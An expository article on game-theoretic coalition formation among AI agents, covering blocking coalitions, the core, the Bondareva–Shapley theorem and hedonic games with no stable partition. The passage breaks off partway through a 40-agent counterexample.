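# Coalition Formation Among Different AI Agents: When Stable Partitions Exist and When They Do Not

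## What does it mean for a division into groups to be stable?

Coalition formation is the part of game theory that studies how decision-makers sort themselves into groups and whether those groups last. Examples in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) include households, political parties, trade unions and research networks. A member of any such group may find that it would do better elsewhere, and if the others it needs to regroup with also prefer the change, the existing groups break up. Roughly, a division into groups is stable when no set of members has both a reason to regroup and the ability to do so, and in some situations no such division exists.

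An agent is any decision-maker in the game, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, and the theory is the same for all of them. In a tutorial on cooperative games and their use in multi-agent systems, Airiau treats people, robots, web services and firms alike as parties that can gain by cooperating. A principal is the person or organisation whose interests an agent should serve. When a traveller sends an AI assistant to book a hotel, the assistant is the agent and the traveller is the principal. A traveller who books without an assistant is both agent and principal.

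### How agents differ

Agents can differ in ability. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) define an agent as a language model in a particular configuration and give each one a capability profile, which is a list of scores between 0 and 1 on skills such as mathematical reasoning, factual knowledge and logical analysis. They treat a group as being as good at each skill as its best member, so a newcomer adds skill only if it outscores every existing member on at least one skill. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents in future markets to also be unequal in their tools, budgets, computing power and data. They also cite early evidence that the more capable of two AI assistants tends to negotiate the better deal for its user.

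Agents can also differ in whose interests they serve. Two copies of one model differ in this way if one buys for a retailer and the other sells for the retailer's supplier. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. They use "miscoordination" for failures to cooperate among agents with the same goal and "conflict" for failures among agents with different goals. Stability is mainly a problem of conflict. Agents that all faithfully serve one principal have no reason to leave the arrangement that is best for that principal, although they may fail to find it. When there are several principals, some agents can leave a group and gain at the expense of those that stay.

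### Coalitions, partitions and blocking

A coalition is any non-empty set of agents, even a single agent, and the grand coalition is the set of all agents. A partition, which much of the literature calls a coalition structure, divides the agents into coalitions so that each agent is in exactly one. This excludes overlapping groups, such as two clubs that share a member. Guo and colleagues defend this restriction for language-model agents. They argue that limits on the rate of calls, on computing budgets and on how much text a model can take in at once keep an agent from contributing to several groups during the same task.

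A value function v gives the total payoff v(S) that each coalition S can secure. Suppose that three AI agents, A, B and C, serve three different principals. Alone, each earns 0. A and B together earn 8, A and C earn 7, B and C earn 6, and all three together earn 10. If AB stands for the coalition of A and B, and so on, the possible partitions are these five:

| Partition | What each coalition earns | Total |
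|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| AB, with C alone | 8, 0 | 8 |
| AC, with B alone | 7, 0 | 7 |
| BC, with A alone | 6, 0 | 6 |
| ABC (the grand coalition) | 10 | 10 |

Stability depends on how each coalition divides its total, because agents decide whether to leave by comparing their own shares. Suppose that A and B form AB and split the 8 equally, while C has nothing. C can propose that A join it in AC and that they divide the 7 into 5 for A and 2 for C. A would gain 1 and C would gain 2. Game theorists call AC a blocking coalition, which is a coalition whose members would all do strictly better by forming it than they do now. B would lose 4, but the definition counts only the members' gains. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, splits the idea into two conditions: every member of the coalition must get more, and the coalition must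 be able to achieve its part of the improvement by its own action.

When coalitions can divide their earnings freely, an outcome consists of a partition and a payoff for every agent, with each coalition in the partition paying out exactly what it earns. A coalition T blocks an outcome precisely when v(T), the amount T can earn, is greater than the sum of its members' present payoffs. T can then pay each member what it has now and divide the excess among all of them. Otherwise, no division of v(T) makes every member better off. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition blocks, i.e., the outcomes in which the members of every possible coalition T together receive at least v(T). The core may contain many outcomes or only one, or it may be empty.

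In the example, the grand coalition can also block. If A and B form a pair and split their earnings equally, the three agents get 4, 4 and 0, but the grand coalition can give them 4.5, 4.5 and 1. It can block every other partition in the same way, because each earns less than 10 in total and the grand coalition can share the difference so that everyone is better off. The three agents must still agree on how to divide the 10. Equal shares of 3⅓ fail because A and B together get 6⅔ but can earn 8 as a pair. Shares of 4, 4 and 2 satisfy A and B, but A and C together get 6 and can earn 7. These are only two of infinitely many divisions, and another might satisfy all three pairs at once.

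A coalition can block a division even if it would not itself last. When A leaves AB to form AC, B has good reason to make a counter-offer, but the definition does not account for this.

### With and without payments

The calculation above assumes that C can offer A any part of the 7. This is possible in a transferable-utility game, where the members of a coalition can divide its value in any way they agree. Such a game fits AI agents whose principals can pay one another. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant pays the other to yield, and the one that yields can spend the money on something its user cares about more.

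The technology for such payments already exists. Cloudflare's developer guide *Agentic Payments* describes how an AI agent requests a service, receives a demand for payment, pays, and repeats the request with proof of payment. The agent needs no account and can use protocols such as x402, which uses digital currency, or the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which also accepts cards. However, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a study of the infrastructure through which independent agents trade, that x402, MPP and a third protocol, AP2, authorise payments without establishing that anyone delivered the agreed work. Agents can put the money in escrow until an evaluator approves its release, but the evaluator may have little evidence about the work. A transferable-utility model of AI agents therefore assumes working enforcement as well as a working payment system.

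It also assumes that a unit of payment is worth the same to everyone. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (1992), the economist Martin Shubik writes that most economists of the 1950s thought this assumption damaging enough to make the theory almost useless. He says the theory's founders adopted it to make the calculations manageable, not because it was logically necessary. Aumann removed the assumption by replacing the single number v(S) with the set of all payoff combinations that the coalition S can bring about for its members. The simpler version is a fair approximation for firms that trade in money, but a worse one for principals who care about, say, privacy or credit for a discovery.

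A hedonic game has no payments or shares to negotiate, so an outcome is just a partition. Each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares only about who is in its own. With three agents, A, B and C, agent A ranks four coalitions: A alone, AB, AC and ABC. A coalition blocks a partition if all its members strictly prefer it to their current coalitions. A partition is core-stable if no coalition blocks it.

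This model suits agents that cannot pay one another, or whose principals do not let them, and agents that must share their earnings by a fixed rule. Guo and colleagues use the hedonic model in this second way, giving every member an equal share of the coalition's value. If the same rule governed A, B and C, A would receive 4 in AB, 3.5 in AC, 3⅓ in the grand coalition and 0 alone, and would rank the coalitions in that order. C could no longer offer A 5, so A would have no reason to leave AB. Whether agents can pay one another can thus change which coalitions block, even when each coalition's earnings stay the same.

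In both models, an agent's payoff does not depend on how the agents outside its coalition are grouped. This is a strong assumption for firms that compete in one market, for example, because a merger of two firms affects their rivals.

### Where the ideas come from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the coalitional description of a game, in which each coalition has a value, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their solution, the stable set, was a set of outcomes that jointly satisfy certain properties. They stressed that their theory was static, describing resting points and leaving the movement towards them for later. Donald Gillies studied stable sets and what they have in common in his 1953 Princeton thesis. Shubik believes that Lloyd Shapley named the core, and recalls remarking at the time that the idea was already present in Francis Edgeworth's 1881 work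 on trade. Aumann credits Gillies with the first explicit definition of the core, whereas Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was the first to define it as a solution, in 1955. Most of this early work assumed that the grand coalition would form. In 1974 Aumann and Dreze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, defined the core and several other solutions for an arbitrary partition, in which each coalition divides its own earnings and makes no payments to other coalitions. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, then gave agents preferences about the group they belong to as well as what they consume, and asked when no individual has both the incentive and the opportunity to change groups. Later work on hedonic games kept only the preferences over groups.

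### The best, the stable and the predicted partition

Three questions about a game of this kind are easy to confuse: which partition yields the most in total, which is stable, and which will form.

The best partition is the one whose groups have the highest total value. In the running example this is the grand coalition, with 10. Larger groups do not always earn more, though. Aumann and Dreze mention two farmers who merge their farms and share the proceeds. Each may then work less carefully, so that output falls despite a better division of labour. Guo and colleagues subtract 0.15 × k^1.3 for coordination from the value of a coalition of k agents. In their worked example of three agents with different strengths, one pair is worth 0.21 and the grand coalition only 0.07, even though it covers more skills. By the same formula each agent is worth at least 0.30 alone, so the best partition leaves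 all three agents on their own.

How closely stability is related to total value depends on whether agents can pay one another. In a transferable-utility game, where they can, every outcome in the core uses a partition with the highest total value. Under a core outcome, each coalition in any rival partition already receives at least its value, because otherwise it would block. Summed over those coalitions, the agents' payoffs are therefore at least as much as the rival partition would earn. However, a partition with the highest total value is not always stable, because there may be no way to divide its proceeds that satisfies every coalition.

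When players can't make payments to one another, a stable partition need not earn the highest possible total. Aumann and Dreze discuss a game, which they credit to Michael Maschler, in which each of three players earns 0 alone, any pair earns 8 and all three together earn 9. If a fixed rule imposes equal shares, each member of a pair gets 4, the most anyone can get in any coalition, so a partition into a pair and a single player is core-stable. That partition earns 8 in total, while the grand coalition would earn 9.

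Maschler wanted to predict what players would do when free to bargain. Suppose that players 1 and 2 happen to meet for lunch without player 3. Aumann and Dreze have little doubt that the two would form a pair on the spot and take 4 each. If they invited player 3, the likely result would be 3 for everyone. They might hope to bring in player 3 for ½ and keep 4¼ each, but player 3's arrival would reopen the negotiation, and either of them could be left out. The predicted outcome is therefore the pair, which is inefficient because it earns 8 in total, while all three together would earn 9. The pair is also unstable in the sense of the core, since player 3 could offer player 1 a share of 5 and keep 3.

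A forecast like this needs information that the value function does not contain, such as who meets whom first and what the players expect from a wider negotiation. Aumann and Dreze also give the example of academics who stay in their own country when they could earn more abroad. Their attachment to it keeps the groups together, although the salaries they bargain over do not reflect it. In *On Coalition Formation* (1979), Shenoy treated coalition formation as a question in its own right, first assuming a rule for what each player would receive in every possible partition and then asking which partitions would result. Among AI agents, who meets whom first might depend on the mechanism that introduces them, such as the registry agents use to find possible partners in the systems that Sun and colleagues describe.

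The same reasoning applies to A, B and C. If A and B find each other first, they can take 4 each, which is more than an equal third of 10. They could do better by admitting C, giving it 1 and keeping 4.5 each. But A and C would then have 5.5 between them, and they could earn 7 together without B.

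## When can the proceeds of cooperation be divided so that no group leaves?

Whether A, B and C can settle on a division of their 10 depends on whether one set of payoffs can meet every coalition's demand at once. Let x(S) stand for the total payoff of the members of S, and N for the grand coalition. If N forms, a division is in the core when it meets two conditions:

- x(N) = v(N)
- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

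Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, separate three levels of stability. A division is efficient if it distributes everything, individually rational if no agent could do better alone, and coalitionally rational if no group could do better on its own. The core is the set of divisions that meet all three requirements. Since n agents can form 2^n − 1 coalitions, a division among three agents must satisfy seven conditions, and a division among thirty must satisfy more than a billion.

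### When several coalitions form

If the agents split into several coalitions, Aumann and Dreze replace the first condition with x(B) = v(B) for each coalition B in the partition. The second condition is unchanged and still covers coalitions that would draw members from several existing ones.

In a new game, A and B earn 8 together, A and C earn 3, B and C earn 2, all three earn 7, and a lone agent earns 0. The grand coalition cannot last, because A and B would leave it to earn 8. The partition that pairs A with B and leaves C alone can last if A takes 5 and B takes 3. A and C then have a total of 5 but would earn only 3 as a pair, while B and C have a total of 3 but would earn only 2.

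All partitions that earn the highest total have the same core, so they support the same payoffs. Let v̂(S) be the most that the members of S can earn by dividing themselves into coalitions. Aumann and Dreze prove that if a partition has a non-empty core, that core is the same as the core of the game with values v̂. This holds because payoffs that satisfy every small coalition also satisfy any larger group made up of them. Only a partition that earns the highest total, v̂(N), can have a non-empty core, and the lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* add that every such partition has one if the game v̂ does.

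Competition between coalitions also limits how differently they can treat similar agents. Suppose two agents in different coalitions are interchangeable, meaning that either would add the same amount to any coalition. Aumann and Dreze show that every division in the core gives them the same payoff. Otherwise, the coalition containing the agent with the higher payoff could replace it with the other and share the difference. In their example, game theorists at different universities all earn the same salary, even if they are worth more to some universities than to others.

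### The three-agent majority game

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a majority vote to show how a core can be empty. Any two of three agents can secure 1, all three together also secure 1, and a lone agent gets nothing. A core division would have to satisfy all of these:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1

Each agent appears in two of the three pairs, so adding the pair conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The agents would need at least 1.5 in total but have only 1, so the core is empty. Forming a pair instead of the grand coalition does not help, because no partition earns more than 1.

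The same calculation shows that no division in Maschler's lunch game keeps every pair from leaving. Each of the three pairs must get at least 8, which adds up to 24. That total counts each player twice, so the players need at least 12 between them, but they have only 9.

### Balanced weights and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

In the majority game, the proof works because the three pairs contain every agent equally often. Balanced weights extend this equal counting to any set of coalitions. Each coalition S gets a weight λ(S) of zero or more, so that for every agent, the weights of the coalitions containing that agent add up to 1. In the majority game, each pair has weight ½ and every other coalition has 0.

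The weights can be read as a work schedule. Each agent has one day of labour, and λ(S) is the fraction of a day that the members of S spend working together as S. If each coalition earns value in proportion to the time it works, the schedule earns the sum of λ(S)v(S) over all coalitions. When every weight is 0 or 1, each agent spends its whole day in one coalition and the schedule is an ordinary partition. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, therefore describes balanced sets of coalitions as "generalized partitions". In his four-agent example, agent 1 spends a third of the day with each of the other three in turn, and those three spend the remaining two-thirds of their day together. Such a schedule is hypothetical, and its earnings measure what the agents' alternatives are worth when each agent's time counts only once.

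The Bondareva–Shapley theorem says that the core of the grand coalition is non-empty if and only if no balanced schedule earns more than v(N):

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for every choice of balanced weights.

If the agents may form other partitions, v̂(N) replaces v(N). Olga Bondareva published the result in the early 1960s, and Lloyd Shapley reached it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

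The proof uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear conditions. It has four steps.

1. Find the smallest total payoff that would satisfy everyone. That is, minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, and let m be the minimum. Since N is itself one of the coalitions, m is at least v(N). The core is non-empty exactly when m = v(N), because then the agents' earnings are enough.

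2. Take any balanced weights, multiply each condition x(S) ≥ v(S) by λ(S), and add the results. On the left, each agent's payoff appears once for every coalition that contains it, and those coalitions' weights add up to 1. The left side is therefore simply x(N), which gives x(N) ≥ Σ λ(S)v(S). No total smaller than a balanced schedule's earnings can satisfy everyone.

3. Find the balanced schedule that earns the most. Linear programmers call this problem the dual of the one in step 1. The duality theorem says that if each problem has at least one permissible solution, their optimal values are equal. Both have one here: very large payoffs satisfy every coalition, and a weight of 1 on N with 0 elsewhere is balanced. So m equals the earnings of the best balanced schedule.

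4. Put steps 1 and 3 together. The core is non-empty exactly when the best balanced schedule earns v(N) and no more.

Step 2 is enough to prove that a core is empty once someone has found the right weights, and by duality such weights exist whenever the core is empty. Only the minimal balanced sets need to be tested, meaning those that contain no smaller balanced set, and Shapley notes that these have at most n members. If a game with thirty agents has an empty core, a list of at most thirty coalitions can prove it, although finding the list may be hard. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, point out that the minimal sets depend only on the number of agents, so a computer can list them once and reuse the list for every game of that size. They produced complete lists for up to seven agents;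 previously, complete lists were known only for up to four.

### The running example

Three agents have only six minimal balanced sets: the five partitions and the set of all three pairs. For A, B and C, the best partition earns 10, but the schedule of half-day pairs earns (8 + 7 + 6)/2 = 10.5. The core is therefore empty, and however the 10 is divided, at least one pair can do better by itself.

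If the grand coalition earned exactly 10.5, only one division would be in the core. Each pair would have to receive exactly what it can earn, which leaves 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 for A, 10.5 − 7 = 3.5 for B and 10.5 − 8 = 2.5 for C. With any higher total, the core contains more than one division. If the total were 12, for example, A could receive anything from 3 to 6.

The grand coalition earns only 2 more than A and B earn as a pair, while each agent has two possible partners competing for it. An outside subsidy of 0.5 would be just enough to make a stable division possible.

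### Games that always have a stable division

In several important families of games, the structure of the game guarantees a non-empty core.

A game is **convex** if every agent adds at least as much by joining a larger coalition as by joining any smaller one inside it. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three warehouse agents. Agents 1 and 2 earn 10 each alone and 26 together. Agent 3 earns 4 alone, agent 3 and either of the others earn 16 together, and all three earn 36. Agent 3 therefore adds 4 alone, 6 when it joins one of the others, and 10 when it joins both.

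One way to find a core division is to have the agents arrive in any order and pay each one what it adds on arrival. In the order 1, 2, 3, the payments are 10, 16 and 10. When a member of any coalition S arrives, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps with others. Because the game is convex, the newcomer adds at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members alone. The total paid to S is therefore at least v(S). Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, also proved that the core of a convex game is its only stable set, the solution that von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed.

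The running example is not convex. A adds 8 when it joins B but only 4 when it joins B and C together.

**Assignment games.** Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, study markets in which each seller has one house, each buyer wants one, and only a seller and a buyer together can create a gain. A larger coalition can do no better than to arrange its members in the most valuable pairs. In their example the possible gains, in thousands of dollars, are as follows:

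| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Seller 2 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Seller 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The best matching gives seller 1's house to buyer 2, seller 2's to buyer 3 and seller 3's to buyer 1, for a total gain of 16. It does not match seller 2 with buyer 2, although they are the most valuable pair. One core division gives the sellers 4, 5.5 and 0 and the buyers 2, 4 and 0.5. Seller 2 and buyer 2 then have 9.5 between them, so they would lose by leaving to trade with each other for a gain of 9. These payoffs correspond to house prices of $22,000, $20,500 and $19,000. A buyer who compares the houses at those prices will choose the one that the best matching assigns.

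A two-sided market always has a core division because part-time partnerships can't earn more in total than full-time ones. The linear program for the best matching lets a seller split a house among several buyers, but some solution with only whole sales always earns as much, so no balanced schedule can beat the best matching. The payoffs that solve the dual program are exactly the core. Any two of A, B and C can pair up, so their half-day pairs can form a triangle. No such triangle can form in a two-sided market, because two sellers cannot trade with each other and neither can two buyers.

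Markets for divisible goods have a non-empty core for a related reason, provided that each trader's valuation is continuous and concave. Concavity means that an average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. Given any balanced schedule, each trader can take the weighted average of the bundles it would have held in its coalitions. The total supply is just enough for this, and each trader values its average bundle at least as highly as its payoff from the schedule.

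Shapley and Shubik also criticise the core as a theory of bargaining. In another of their examples, eight sellers each have a horse and ten buyers each want one. In the core, five horses are sold at a single price between $21 and $21.50. The buyer with the sixth-highest valuation, $21, gets nothing, even though the lowest core price would fall to $20 if this buyer left, and the sellers would lose by that. The sellers likewise get nothing extra for their power to stop all trade by acting together. The core depends only on what each coalition can earn by itself, not on the harm it can do by refusing to cooperate. For this reason, Shapley and Shubik dislike the word "block" and prefer to say that a coalition can "improve upon" an outcome.

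In a voting game, each coalition either wins and earns 1 or loses and earns 0. If the grand coalition wins, the core is non-empty if and only if some agent has a veto, meaning that it belongs to every winning coalition. Giving a veto player the whole 1 is stable because every winning coalition includes that player and so already receives all it could earn. If nobody has a veto, then for each agent there is a winning coalition that excludes it. The members of that coalition must together receive the whole 1 or they would leave, so the excluded agent gets 0. This applies to every agent, so nobody can receive anything, although there is 1 to distribute. The core of the three-agent majority game is therefore empty, since any two agents can win without the third.

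### Payment by average contribution

The Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953, is a widely used rule for sharing joint earnings. It pays each agent the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the agents could arrive. In a convex game, paying each agent what it adds in any one order gives a division in the core. An average of core divisions is also in the core, so the Shapley value is too. For the warehouse agents, it is about 14.67, 14.67 and 6.67.

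In other games the Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core is non-empty. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a glove market. Agents 1 and 2 each have a left glove, agent 3 has the only right glove, and a matching pair is worth 1. Agent 3 has a veto, so the only core division gives it everything. Agent 1 adds 1 in only one of the six possible orders of arrival, when it comes second after agent 3. The same holds for agent 2, so the Shapley value is 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Agents 1 and 3 together receive 5/6, but they could leave with their pair of gloves and get 1.

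The Shapley value exists even when the core is empty. In the running example it gives A about 3.83, B 3.33 and C 2.83. A and B together receive 7.17 but could earn 8 without C, so this division is not stable. Garrido-Merchán recommends the Shapley value for training agents that belong to one owner, partly because small changes in coalition values cause only small changes in payment. He considers the core the relevant test for independently owned agents, which can leave.

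### Dividing credit for AI output

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses core conditions to set payments to people whose work an AI system draws on when it answers a question. The players are the creators of the documents in the model's context window, the text it is given to work from. The value v(S) of a group S of creators is what the answer would be worth if the model used only that group's documents. In the experiments, this value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

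This is a voting game, so the core is empty unless some document is indispensable. If a single web page and a separate group of pages can each answer the question, a division in the core would have to give the whole reward to both, which is impossible. Harris and colleagues therefore look for the least core, the set of divisions that minimize the largest underpayment to any coalition.

With 32 documents there are more than four billion coalitions, too many to check. The method starts with a few coalitions and computes the best division for those alone. It then searches for a coalition that receives less than its value under this division, adds it to the list and recomputes, until a search finds no more. The search either samples coalitions at random or asks a language model which ones probably receive too little. Gemini 3 Flash values each coalition in two calls, first answering the question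 from that coalition's documents only and then grading the answer.

They tested this on 32 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for answering questions from several web pages, and 32 that they generated. They measured underpayment on 4,096 randomly chosen coalitions, ignoring the worst 1% because the model's grading is noisy. On BrowseComp-Plus, random search reached an underpayment of about 0.64 with a median of roughly 2,200 calls, while an earlier sampling method needed 8,192. Searches guided by a language model typically finished in 64 to 145 calls across the two sets, with underpayments between 0.51 and 0.80.

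A shortfall of 0.64 is large for a total reward of 1, but better computation could remove only part of it. If two separate groups can each answer the question, they cannot both receive more than half the reward, so one must fall short by at least 0.5. On a question with ten documents, the method reached a shortfall of 0.5 in 30 to 60 calls, while the sampling method needed about 1,000.

The faster searches also changed which documents received no credit. With a language model guiding the search, at most 2% of irrelevant documents received credit, but up to 47% of the documents labelled as sufficient by themselves received none. The sampling method missed only 3.6% of the sufficient documents but credited 72% of the irrelevant ones. A platform that wants to avoid underpaying useful contributors might reasonably use the slower search.

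All these divisions depend on the model's estimates of v(S), and even rare mistakes can matter a great deal. Harris and colleagues describe a case in which only one half of the documents answers the question, but the estimates treat either half as sufficient. With 32 documents, the estimates would be wrong for only about one coalition in 65,000. The true game has a division that underpays no coalition, but in the estimated game every division underpays some coalition by at least 0.5.

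## How can a game have no stable partition at all?

In a hedonic game, every partition can have a blocking coalition, even with only three agents. In a game with payments, the core is empty when the coalitions together demand more than there is to divide, but that explanation doesn't apply to a hedonic game, which has no total to divide.

### Three roommates

Suppose that a, b and c can share rooms in pairs. Agent a would rather live with b than with c, b would rather live with c than with a, and c would rather live with a than with b. Each of them prefers either partner to living alone, and prefers living alone to a room for three:

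- a: ab > ac > a > abc
- b: bc > ab > b > abc
- c: ac > bc > c > abc

Woeginger uses these preferences to show that all five partitions fail:

| Partition | A coalition that blocks it | Why its members gain |
|---|---|---|
| abc | a alone | a prefers living alone to a room for three |
| ab, with c alone | bc | b gets its first choice and c is no longer alone |
| bc, with a alone | ac | c gets its first choice and a is no longer alone |
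| ac, with b alone | ab | a gets its first choice and b is no longer alone |
| a, b and c each alone | ab | both prefer company |

In each partition with a pair, one member of the pair is with its second choice of partner. Its first choice is the agent left out, which is always willing to pair with it.

The problem goes back to *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962), which describes four boys who must divide into two pairs of roommates. Three of the boys have the circular preferences above, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever has to room with the fourth boy wants to move out, and one of the other two is glad to take him in. The example appears just before the proof that a stable matching always exists in a marriage market, where each pair has one member from each of two sides.

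Agents A, B and C from the earlier example could not be in this position if they split each coalition's earnings equally. Both members of a pair would receive the same amount, so the circle would require BC to earn more than AB, AB more than AC, and AC more than BC, which is impossible. The roommates can form a circle only because the two members of a pair may disagree about how good the pair is. Conditions that guarantee a core-stable partition typically work by limiting such disagreement.

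### Agents who care only about group size

The roommates' trouble might seem to come from their personal likes and dislikes. In an anonymous game, agents have no such feelings, and each one cares only about how many members its coalition has. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (1999), in *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game*, show that anonymity does not guarantee a core-stable partition either. Their counterexample has seven agents. The following game has only five, which makes it quicker to check:

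| Agent | Group sizes, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, then 2, then 1 |
| 2 | 2, then 4, then 1 |
| 3 | 4, then 3, then 1 |
| 4 | 4, then 3, then 1 |
| 5 | 4, then 1 |

Every agent would rather be alone than in a group whose size is not on its list. Agent 2's list could belong to a tennis player who likes singles best and doubles second, and who would rather stay at home than play in a group of three.

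Only agents 1 and 2 accept a group of two, only 1, 3 and 4 accept a group of three, and only 2, 3, 4 and 5 accept a group of four. Nobody accepts a group of five. The only groups of two or more that can last are therefore {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4,5}. Any two of these share a member, so a stable partition could contain at most one of them, with everyone else alone.

- If {1,2} forms, {1,3,4} blocks. Agent 1 prefers three to two, and agents 3 and 4 are alone.
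- If {1,3,4} forms, {2,3,4,5} blocks. Agents 3 and 4 prefer four to three, and agents 2 and 5 are alone.
- If {2,3,4,5} forms, {1,2} blocks. Agent 2 prefers two to four, and agent 1 is alone.

If every agent is alone, any of the three groups blocks the partition. The agents do not care who their companions are, but their preferences about group size leave only one possible membership for each group, so the groups behave like the three pairs of roommates.

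### Agents who add up their feelings about one another

In an additively separable game, each agent assigns a number to every other agent and values a coalition at the sum of its numbers for the other members. Values are symmetric if any two agents assign each other the same number. Symmetry rules out the roommates' preferences, in which a values b more than c, b values c more than a, and c values a more than b. The number a and b share would have to be larger than the number a and c share, which would have to be larger than the number b and c share, which would have to be larger than the number a and b share, and this is impossible.

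With six agents, however, larger groups can bring the problem back. The values below follow an example by Banerjee and colleagues:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 6 | 4 | −33 | 4 | 5 |
| **2** | 6 | – | 5 | −33 | −33 | −33 |
| **3** | 4 | 5 | – | 6 | 4 | −33 |
| **4** | −33 | −33 | 6 | – | 5 | −33 |
| **5** | 4 | −33 | 4 | 5 | – | 6 |
| **6** | 5 | −33 | −33 | −33 | 6 | – |

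No agent's positive values add up to more than 19, so a single companion at −33 makes any coalition worse than being alone. This leaves nine pairs and four groups of three. Three of those groups matter most: {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {1,5,6}. Suppose that the agents start from {1,2,3}, {5,6} and {4}, and that whenever a coalition breaks up, its remaining members stay together. Their payoffs are then as follows:

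| Partition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {5,6}, {4} | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | {3,4,5} |
| {3,4,5}, {1,2}, {6} | 6 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0 | {1,5,6} |
| {1,5,6}, {3,4}, {2} | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 11 | {1,2,3} |

In the first row, forming {3,4,5} would raise agent 3's payoff from 9 to 10, agent 4's from 0 to 11 and agent 5's from 6 to 9. When they leave, agents 1 and 2 remain as a pair and agent 6 is alone. Agents 1, 5 and 6 can then all gain by joining together, and the third move restores the original partition. The six payoffs add up to 42 in every row, so in each move three agents together gain exactly what the other three lose.

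A complete proof must also cover partitions outside this chain. The three groups overlap, so a partition contains at most one of them. If it contains {1,2,3}, then {3,4,5} blocks however the other agents are arranged, because agents 4 and 5 can get at most 6 each without agents 1 and 3. The same argument, with the numbers shifted, applies to the other two groups. If the partition contains none of the three, nobody gets more than 8, the payoff to each member of {1,3,5}. Each member of {1,2,3} would get at least 9, so that group blocks.

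Symmetric values guarantee a partition that no single agent wants to leave for another group, but they don't guarantee a core-stable one. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel (2015), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, confuse these two kinds of stability in passing when they credit Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson with proving that every symmetric game of this kind has a core-stable partition. The six agents above are a counterexample.

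Without symmetry, a game with just five agents can lack a stable partition. In Woeginger's example, the agents sit at a round table, and each values its left neighbour at 2, its right neighbour at 1 and the other two agents at −4. An agent grouped with a non-neighbour would rather be alone, so only single agents and pairs of neighbours could be stable groups. Two neighbours who are both alone would form a pair, which leaves only partitions with two pairs of neighbours and one agent alone. The agent to the right of the lone agent is then paired with its own right neighbour, whom it values at 1. It would rather pair with the lone agent, whom it values at 2, and the lone agent would also gain.

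After this move, the abandoned agent sits two places to the right of the agent that was alone before. Each move shifts the position of the lone agent two places in this way, so it returns to its starting place after five moves. With six agents and the same rule, three pairs of neighbours would be stable, because no agent would be alone and able to make an offer.

### Agents who care about the average

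A large group can also lose its appeal because friends make up a smaller share of it. In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's value for its coalition is the sum of its values for the members, with itself counted as 0, divided by the coalition's size. In *Fractional Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2018) suggest political parties as an application, because a politician may want as many of a party's members as possible to be like-minded, while a growing party tends to take in people who disagree.

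In the simplest version, any two agents are either friends, who value each other at 1, or strangers, who value each other at 0. If agents added up these values, the grand coalition would always be core-stable, since no one could have more friends in a smaller group. But if each agent divides its total by the size of the group, a smaller group can be better. Aziz and colleagues describe six agents in two trios of mutual friends, where each agent also has one friend in the other trio. In the grand coalition, each agent has three friends in a group of six and gets 1/2. In its own trio, each has two friends in a group of three and gets 2/3. The division into these two trios is the only core-stable partition.

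Whether every game of mutual friendship has a core-stable partition was an open question until Brandl and colleagues found a counterexample with 40 agents. It consists of cliques, which are groups in which everyone is a friend of everyone else. There are five cliques of three called A1 to A5, five cliques of two called B1 to B5, and five cliques of three called C1 to C5. Some pairs of cliques are also friends, meaning that every member of one is a friend of every member of the other. The numbers run in a circle, so that 1 follows 5:

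- Each A clique is friends with the C clique of the same number, the B clique of the same number and the B clique one number lower.
- Each C clique is also friends with the B clique two numbers lower, so C1 is friends with B4 and C3 with B1.

To see how blocking can go on forever in this network, suppose A1, B1 and B5 are together, B4 is with C1, each of the other four A cliques is with its own C clique, and B2 and B3 are each alone.

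1. A3 leaves C3 and joins B2 and B3. The members of A3 go from 5/6 to 6/7, and those of B2 and B3 from 1/2 to 4/7.
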